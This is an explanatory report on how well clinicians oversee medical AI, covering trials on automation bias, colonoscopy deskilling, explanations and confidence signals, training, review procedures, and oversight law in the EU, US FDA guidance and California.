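Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of visits. A review of safety reports found no case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. Sofi writes in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths were judged potentially preventable if clinicians had followed AI alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

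The later randomized trial, in which Penda added no incentives to use the tool, found no significant effect on treatment failures. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. That figure is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment makes sense because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other, but a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

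The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. According to WEMU, co-author Bilal Mateen thinks a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. We know that clinicians in these clinics ignored many good warnings, but we won't know how much this harmed patients until someone runs a trial that large.

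### A test on live thyroid patients

At Penda, the AI mostly checked the clinician. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which clinicians judged the software's diagnosis. They asked 20 people in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. The participants were eight final-year medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound regularly.

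Participants had ten minutes per patient. They first graded the lump on a standard risk scale; the grade and the lump's size together determine whether to take a biopsy. Participants then chose an image for S-Detect, a program built into the ultrasound machine, which labelled the lump "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". They could then revise their grade.

Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate on average before they saw the AI's diagnosis and 69.2% accurate afterwards. They changed their recommendation in only 11 of 90 assessments, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the changes and the senior trainees made one. With so few changes, it could easily be chance that more went from right to wrong.

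The program's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was using it, although the patients were the same. It recognized the one cancer in only 15% of scans. The AI analyzed only the image the operator had chosen, so a poor operator could get a poor second opinion. This limits its value as an independent check, much as a language model's advice can suffer when the model is given the clinician's mistaken diagnosis first.

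This experiment used the software's own mistakes on real patients, unlike the experiments with planted errors. It was still not ordinary care, since the patients had volunteered and the answers didn't affect their treatment. Five patients, only one with cancer, are also too few to show how the program would perform in a clinic. The small number of changes suggests most participants didn't simply defer to the AI, but they may also have ignored its good advice.

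### Finding adenomas without AI in Poland

Clinicians can check an AI's work only if they have the skill to recognize its mistakes. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 72% of physicians said they used AI, and 88% had at least some concern about skill loss. But there is little direct evidence on whether skills are declining.

Deskilling is a clinician's loss of unaided ability after working with automation. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had started using it on other days.

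The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

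If the fall reflects a loss of skill, it happened within three months, and doctors with so much experience seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may have changed how they searched. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might keep searching less widely when the AI is off. This kind of complacency might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

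But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed, such as workload. After AI arrived, the same doctors performed 1,382 eligible colonoscopies (648 without AI and 734 with it), 74% more than before. The increase was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived. Doctors with more patients may inspect the bowel faster and miss small growths, even if they have never used AI.

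The study didn't adjust for workload. As Zhou points out, it also didn't report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera out. Haste would be a plausible explanation if withdrawal times had fallen along with detection, but deskilling would look more likely if they hadn't changed. The number of procedures doesn't show whether doctors were rushed, because the centres might have added sessions without making each one busier.

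Sánchez adds changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. The comparison would have been much stronger with similar centres that grew busier over the same winter but didn't introduce AI.

Whether patients were harmed is also uncertain. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out a difference, but these results don't show that doctors were missing more of the most serious growths.

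### Looking for the effect elsewhere

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a common substitute for the adenoma rate, which requires laboratory tests.

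| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group differed significantly from its starting point once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% in Poland. For experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as Poland's looks unlikely there.

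This is good evidence against a general rule that AI quickly makes doctors worse, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The two studies measured different things, and the Polish doctors still used AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden some skill loss, especially among the beginners. Three of the beginners performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

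Other evidence is mildly reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's results as a sign that doctors learn from AI.

If deskilling is real, it could also make AI look more effective in trials than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in such trials may have done worse without AI because they had got used to having it. Part of the 8-point difference would then come from a decline in the comparison group's performance. To test this, researchers would need to know whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

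### Trainees who never learn the skill

Never-skilling means that trainees never acquire an ability because software does the work from the start. An experienced radiologist who stops searching scans carefully may recover the habit after a few weeks without AI, but a trainee who has always looked at the software's marks first has no habit to recover. Comparing doctors before and after they use AI can't detect this, because the trainee's unaided performance never falls. Researchers have to compare people trained with and without AI, and test both groups without it.

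Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later performance of endoscopists trained with AI and those trained conventionally. They concluded that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so a few talented trainees could have produced the difference.

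Clinicians at Penda may have learned from AI Consult too. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but not among those who couldn't. Those who saw the alerts seem to have started avoiding some mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned what to write in the notes to prevent an alert. Nobody tested them after taking the tool away.

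Whether a tool builds or replaces a skill may depend on what the clinician has to do when using it. AI Consult responds to work the clinician has already done, so she still has to attempt a diagnosis. Trainees get less practice with software that supplies a diagnosis before they have attempted one.

### Which skills may lapse

Skill loss weakens oversight by making clinicians less likely to notice errors. In the earlier example with 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, about 47 wrong results remained after review. If clinicians noticed only 40% of the errors instead of 60% and nothing else changed, about 55 would remain, more than the 50 without any review. The hospital might not notice the change, because its clinicians would still be reviewing every output.

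In the experiments with planted errors, doctors with less experience or knowledge were usually easier to mislead. This suggests that less skilled doctors are worse at checking AI output, but it doesn't show that using AI reduces skill.

One reply is that doctors have always given up skills when better tools arrived. Laboratories use machines to count blood cells, and few doctors need to know how to do it by hand. If a doctor who has lost some skill finds more adenomas with AI than a skilled doctor does alone, patients may be better off, and insisting on unaided skill for its own sake could lead to more deaths.

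It seems safe to let a skill lapse if the tool is reliably available, something else catches the tool's mistakes, and clinicians don't need the skill for other work. Blood counts largely meet these conditions because laboratories test their machines against known samples and have specialists look at unusual results. Colonoscopy meets them less well because the AI may be switched off or unavailable, and the doctor is usually the only person who can notice a growth it failed to mark.

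A hospital could still decide that its doctors no longer need to find adenomas unaided. But it could then no longer cite the doctor's review as the safeguard. It would have to arrange backup for days when the software fails and find another way to catch the growths the software misses.

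## Measures meant to improve checking: explanations, confidence signals and training

When a doctor's review is the only safeguard against an AI's mistakes, the hospital has good reason to improve that review. It could explain each output, flag doubtful ones, train clinicians or change how they check outputs. These measures should help clinicians reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, because simply making clinicians more suspicious can do more harm than good.

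### What an explanation shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If software diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, a red patch might cover the lower left lung. The patch shows the doctor which area most influenced the diagnosis, but not why the model classified what was there as pneumonia. It would look the same if the model had misclassified fluid from heart failure as pneumonia.

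For blood results and other records, software can list the most influential features instead. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used a common method called SHAP to explain predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. SHAP gives each feature a positive score if it pushed the prediction towards hospital and a negative score if it pushed towards home. A patient might get a large positive score for a blood test showing inflammation and a small negative one for being young. The list would look just as sensible if a nurse had entered another patient's blood test by mistake.

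A rationale written in ordinary language may have little to do with how the software reached its answer. Sometimes one model makes the diagnosis and a language model then writes a justification for it, which it can do even when the diagnosis is wrong. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, repeat a warning that after-the-fact explanations are "fool's gold" because they give people the false impression that they understand the model better.

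Bergomi and colleagues showed ten clinicians ten predictions each, with explanations. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. They still agreed with 86% on average, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, even if they accepted every right one. But a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made clinicians more likely to agree.

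### Clinicians who saw why the AI was wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known randomized test, run in 2022 and early 2023. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They were 73.0% accurate without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a systematically biased model for three others. About half also saw image-based explanations.

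The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations recovered about a fifth of that loss, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

In this case the explanations did contain evidence of the error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the biased model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have looked closely, or may not have realized that a patch of colour over the bones should make them distrust the diagnosis.

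Other studies of explanations have found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but the difference between the two AI results wasn't statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when the AI gave explanations than when the same kind of AI gave none. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error.

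Written step-by-step reasoning seemed to do better in a trial with 101 US radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each radiologist 20 published cases with scans. Some radiologists had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis and the list did not significantly improve accuracy.

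Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%) and because radiologists were somewhat more likely to follow it when it was right. An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning made no significant difference in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

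The list did worst, with radiologists accepting its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. However, the model made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and on only four to seven cases in each, so the 80% and 30% figures aren't strictly comparable.

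Rationales also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were about 126 words longer than its plain ones, which adds roughly half a minute of reading. A radiologist reading 40 scans in a four-hour session would spend about 20 minutes on the extra text.

### The same explanations for doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations mislead people with less medical knowledge more easily. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared laypeople with primary care physicians. In one experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In the other, 153 physicians looked at 12 photographs and entered up to three possible diagnoses, a much harder task.

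In Xu and colleagues' study, all participants saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, a rationale by a version of GPT-4 that could read images, or nothing more. The researchers also varied whether participants gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's.

The AI was right about 10 of the 12 moles that each layperson saw. On average it raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right.

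| What laypeople saw with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The rationale produced both the biggest gain and the biggest loss. In one case, the AI had labelled a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and the language model, which had to explain that label, wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so the explanation sounded convincing to people who didn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

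Because the AI was usually right, people who saw the rationale still did best overall. If the changes in the table also held for less accurate software, the rationale would remain better than confidence alone until accuracy fell below about 58%. A higher average score doesn't help someone whose melanoma the software has called harmless, though, and the rationale makes that person more likely to believe the software.

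The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Lead author Orson Xu says in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. The physicians also resisted a lot of good advice. The AI was right on roughly four in five images, but with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases, so they often listed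 it but ranked another diagnosis higher.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. Because both groups did the same task, this supports the idea that medical knowledge protects people from over-relying on AI. The written rationale raised physicians' accuracy less than the plain diagnosis did (17.7 points against 25.8), but the difference wasn't significant. The rationale did help physicians know when they were likely to be right, as the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with it and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague, so more accurate confidence could be useful even if her first answer is no better.

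### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues counted people as "deferential" if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 percentage points on average, though the increase wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the share rose most in those who saw the written rationale, by 19.0 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls the order of information a weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong advice.

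The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is three or four physicians. The measure also works poorly for such a hard task. A physician who never looked at the AI's answer and was right 11.5% of the time would get two given images wrong about 78% of the time, and would then be counted as deferential.

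Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order in either group. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which seems about right.

### Warning lights for doubtful advice

Software can indicate how far to trust each answer instead of giving reasons for it. Ideally, doctors would then spend their time on the doubtful cases. This works only if the signal is lower when the advice is wrong, but a model's own confidence can be high whether its advice is right or wrong.

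In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of a signal that came partly from other models. The 72 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice for three of the cases.

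Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without removing any options. It had two parts. One was an anchor that told them how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, so that they wouldn't expect perfection. The other was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average would set the colour:

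- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it was above that but below 100%;
- green only if it was 100%.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that changing the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. Planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points in the original Qazi trial, so the nudge might recover about half of that loss, though the interval ranges from a tenth to nearly all of it.

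The trial tested both parts together, so either could be responsible. The main result also combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the lights made physicians reject good advice, which they could well have done. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a correct answer at 95%, 90% and 80%, their average is 88%, which is below 90%, so the light is red. If they all rate it at 95%, the light is orange, because green requires 100%. Much of the correct advice could therefore be orange, and physicians who see orange all day may stop noticing it, as with any alert that appears too often.

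Planted errors probably also make the lights look better than they would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's text, and another model may spot these easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because the patient's illness looks very much like another, the other models may make it too. GPT-5.1 was due to rate advice from its own model family.

The lights take a second or two to read. The plan gave both groups about 75 minutes, or twelve and a half minutes per case, so physicians had to fit any extra checking into that time. A doctor with six minutes per case might see the red light but have no time to act on it.

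### Courses on AI's weaknesses

Training is the most common response to automation bias and probably the least tested. A course can teach doctors that language models invent facts, sound confident when they are wrong, and are more accurate for some groups of patients than others. Doctors who take such a course should then check more carefully and know what to look for.

Wrong advice still influenced the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* after 20 hours of training. The nudge trial also suggests that training alone is not enough, since it required at least ten hours of training and the nudge still helped.

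To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to train some doctors and not others. No published trial seems to have done this and then tested the doctors with planted errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had no untrained group, since all 60 physicians had been trained. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* was a pilot in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot, but the lecture was part of the exercise, so its effect is unknown.

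In a proper test, half of the doctors, chosen at random, would take the course now and the rest would take it later. After the first group had finished the course and before the second group started it, both would diagnose cases with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice. If the course only made doctors suspicious, those who had taken it would reject more of both the right and the wrong advice.

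Medical expertise may help clinicians check AI more than general lessons about AI do. Among the physicians and students Xu and colleagues studied, those with more expertise in skin disease were less deferential. A doctor who knows that AI makes mistakes still has to recognize a particular mistake. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. If so, a course that covers only AI doesn't address physicians' tendency to follow wrong advice from other people.

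Practice on realistic mistakes might work better than lectures. One sensible idea, still only a proposal, comes from *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, which suggests simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and a pause whenever the AI conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. For example, the software might recommend more fluid for a patient whose lungs are already filling with it.

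Twenty hours of training takes as much of a doctor's time as 200 six-minute checks. That would be a small amount of time for a benefit that lasted years, but nobody knows whether the benefit lasts that long.

### Changing how clinicians do the check

A hospital could also change the steps of the review. The times below are rough estimates for the same session of 40 scans, based on the assumptions in the second column.

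| Measure | Assumption | Extra time per session | Tested in medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement first | 20 seconds per scan | 13 minutes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Give a reason for accepting as well as rejecting | 10 seconds per scan | 7 minutes | No |
| Slip known errors into the queue | One extra scan in 100, six minutes each | 2 minutes | Not in a working clinic |
| Use a second AI as checker | Flags one scan in ten, three extra minutes each | 12 minutes | Partly |

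Doctors can be asked to record their own judgement, such as "no fracture", before they see the software's answer. The answer then can't anchor that first judgement, and any later change of mind is on record. Zewe suggests that software could then point out other conditions to consider. But the evidence that this order leads to better decisions is weak. Xu and colleagues found similar final accuracy whether doctors gave their judgement before or after seeing the software's answer, and the tool-to-teammate trial found no clear overall difference between the two orders. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards.

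Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment doesn't seem to help people notice that the AI is getting worse, either. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment with 48 participants in which the AI became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Half of them gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Afterwards, only three people in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked whether the system had changed, 33.3% of those who had judged first said it had become less reliable, compared with 41.7% of the others. Those who judged first also lost confidence in their initial assessments, although these were no less accurate than before. Some of them may have blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements with the AI.

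The strongest reason to record a first judgement may be that it lets the hospital count helpful and harmful switches. If doctors record a first judgement for only one scan in ten, it takes just over one minute instead of 13.

Asking doctors for a reason whether they accept or reject the AI's suggestion would stop acceptance from being the easier option. The hospital could also learn something about how doctors use the tool. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their grade after seeing the AI's gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. The study did not test whether having to give a reason improved their decisions.

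Doctors may click the first reason on the menu, and a reason like "Agree with AI" can be entered without opening the scan. Asking for one specific observation, such as "smooth edge, unchanged since 2024", would make this harder because doctors would have to look at the scan to answer honestly. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke similarly propose brief questions or a checklist for doctors who use AI to estimate a patient's chance of surviving a year after treatment, but they did not test this.

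A hospital could occasionally insert a scan with a known answer and a wrong AI reading into a radiologist's queue, then tell her straight afterwards whether she caught the error. Suppose she reads 200 scans a week and the software makes one real error among them. Two planted errors a week would triple the number she encounters, giving her more reason to keep looking. She would also get feedback immediately, whereas she often wouldn't learn of a real miss until months later. With 20 radiologists, the hospital would get about 40 tests a week, enough to estimate its detection rate within a few months.

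Planted scans must never lead to a treatment or enter a real patient's record. They also have to look ordinary, with earlier images and a referral letter, or radiologists would soon learn to recognize them. If radiologists found too many planted errors, they might start to distrust software that is nearly always right.

A second AI that checks the first one's output could direct doctors to the cases that most need attention. The traffic light in the nudge trial is the closest thing to a test of this. Whether a second AI helps depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes and how doctors react when the second finds nothing wrong.

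Suppose an AI makes 50 errors and doctors alone catch 60% of them, or 30. With a checker, they look hard at flagged cases and catch 90% of the errors there, but they relax about the rest and catch only 20%. If the checker flags 40 of the 50 errors, doctors catch 36 of those and two of the other ten, or 38 in total. If it flags only 20, because it tends to miss errors in the same cases the AI gets wrong, they catch 18 and six, or 24 in total, which is fewer than they catch alone. On these assumptions, the checker has to flag at least 29 of the 50 errors to help.

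## Legal duties to oversee, and who is liable when oversight fails

A hospital could adopt none of these measures and still comply with most current law. Laws on medical AI generally require that a qualified person be able to check an output, but they seldom require evidence that the checks catch errors. If a missed error harms a patient, courts mostly use older rules on negligence and defective products to decide who pays.

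### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, classify most clinical AI tools as high-risk and treat hospitals as deployers.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

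- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles cover three of the four conditions for substantive oversight described earlier. Neither mentions the fourth, time, but a hospital that gives a radiologist four minutes for a check that takes six would struggle to argue that she has the necessary support.

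The word "effectively" suggests that a signature isn't enough, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and neither article requires hospitals to count the errors their clinicians catch. The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the problem. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had studied AI's weaknesses, and wrong advice still misled them.

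Breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could probably fine a hospital that let untrained staff oversee its software, but would have a harder case against one whose trained and authorized staff approved nearly all of its output.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline and cited an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The EU has since postponed the deadline, and the amendments were in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The high-risk obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products covered by EU safety law, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

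Medical devices belong to the second group. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that they remain subject to the high-risk requirements alongside the EU's device regulations, because lawmakers rejected a proposal to treat them differently in the final compromise. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so some hospital software may have to comply by the earlier date.

### The FDA's test of independent review

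US device law doesn't oblige doctors to check AI output. Instead, it uses the possibility of a check to help decide which software the FDA regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The agency explains how it interprets them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January. The software must:

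1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they built it and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also indicate when a patient's data are missing or unusual. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies can meet the criterion if it shows the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and which studies best match the patient.

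The FDA gives more weight to lack of time than the AI Act does. It says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also warns that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems, but it will enforce them for software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. National Law Review notes that the FDA now addresses urgency mostly under the fourth criterion instead of the third.

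The test concerns what a developer intends and discloses, not what doctors do, so software doesn't become a device if busy doctors never open the study reports. Developers may sometimes need to test whether professionals can use the information, but the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that those professionals reject wrong recommendations. The guidance is non-binding, so developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

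The clinician's check therefore matters most for software that passes the criteria, because the FDA doesn't review it as a device. Software that reads medical images always fails the first criterion, even though a radiologist can check its result against the same scan. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that many risk scores in emergency departments are local products that nobody regulates, and that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and also unregulated.

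### What California deleted

California's AB 1979 comes closer to imposing a direct duty to protect clinicians' judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Assembly Member Mia Bonta authored the bill, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it.

AB 1979 became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March draft, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) covers both April drafts. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows what lawmakers had deleted by July. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted.

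| Version | Rule about clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|
| March | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| Early April | No AI that replaces professional judgement |
| Late April | No clinical decision based solely on the software's output, and a professional must exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| July | Reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |
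| Enacted | Same as July, but without the July draft's penalties for facilities and clinics |

Doctors had good reason to oppose the early drafts. The California Medical Association argued that a ban on replacing professional judgement would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment and clinical documentation, even under a physician's direct supervision. The late April version largely met this objection by letting doctors use any AI as long as they also exercised their own judgement. Lawmakers then removed the requirement to exercise judgement as well.

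Hospitals' opposition eased as the bill was softened. In May, the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (Farouk, 2026) urged Assembly members to vote against the bill. The association's *Bill Tracker* lists its position on the final version as neutral.

Bonta's own case for the bill suggests that its final wording may have little effect. Bonta cited a 2023 study, whose figures match those of Jabbour and colleagues, and concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The clinicians in that trial retained the ability to exercise independent judgement, since they had the patient's information and were free to reject the biased model's diagnosis, but many still made errors.

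### Approving sixty decisions at once

Suppose a clinic's software reviews blood pressure records overnight and proposes new doses for 60 patients. In the morning, a doctor sees the list with a button marked "approve all". She has ten minutes before her first appointment, or ten seconds per patient, so she presses the button.

The clinic would almost certainly have broken the law under the late April draft, because only the software's output supported those decisions. Under the enacted law, the clinic can argue that the doctor retained the ability to judge because she could have opened any record and changed the dose. A patient could reply that nobody can exercise judgement in ten seconds and that a clinic taking reasonable steps would have given the doctor more time.

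The statute doesn't settle this, because it doesn't define "reasonable steps" or "independent professional judgment", set a minimum review time, limit how many outputs a clinician may approve at once, or require a record of what the clinician looked at. It prohibits AI from independently performing any clinical function reserved by law for licensed professionals (Utah, by contrast, has granted a waiver for AI prescribing). A court might decide that software whose proposals nobody reads is acting independently, but the statute doesn't define "independently" either.

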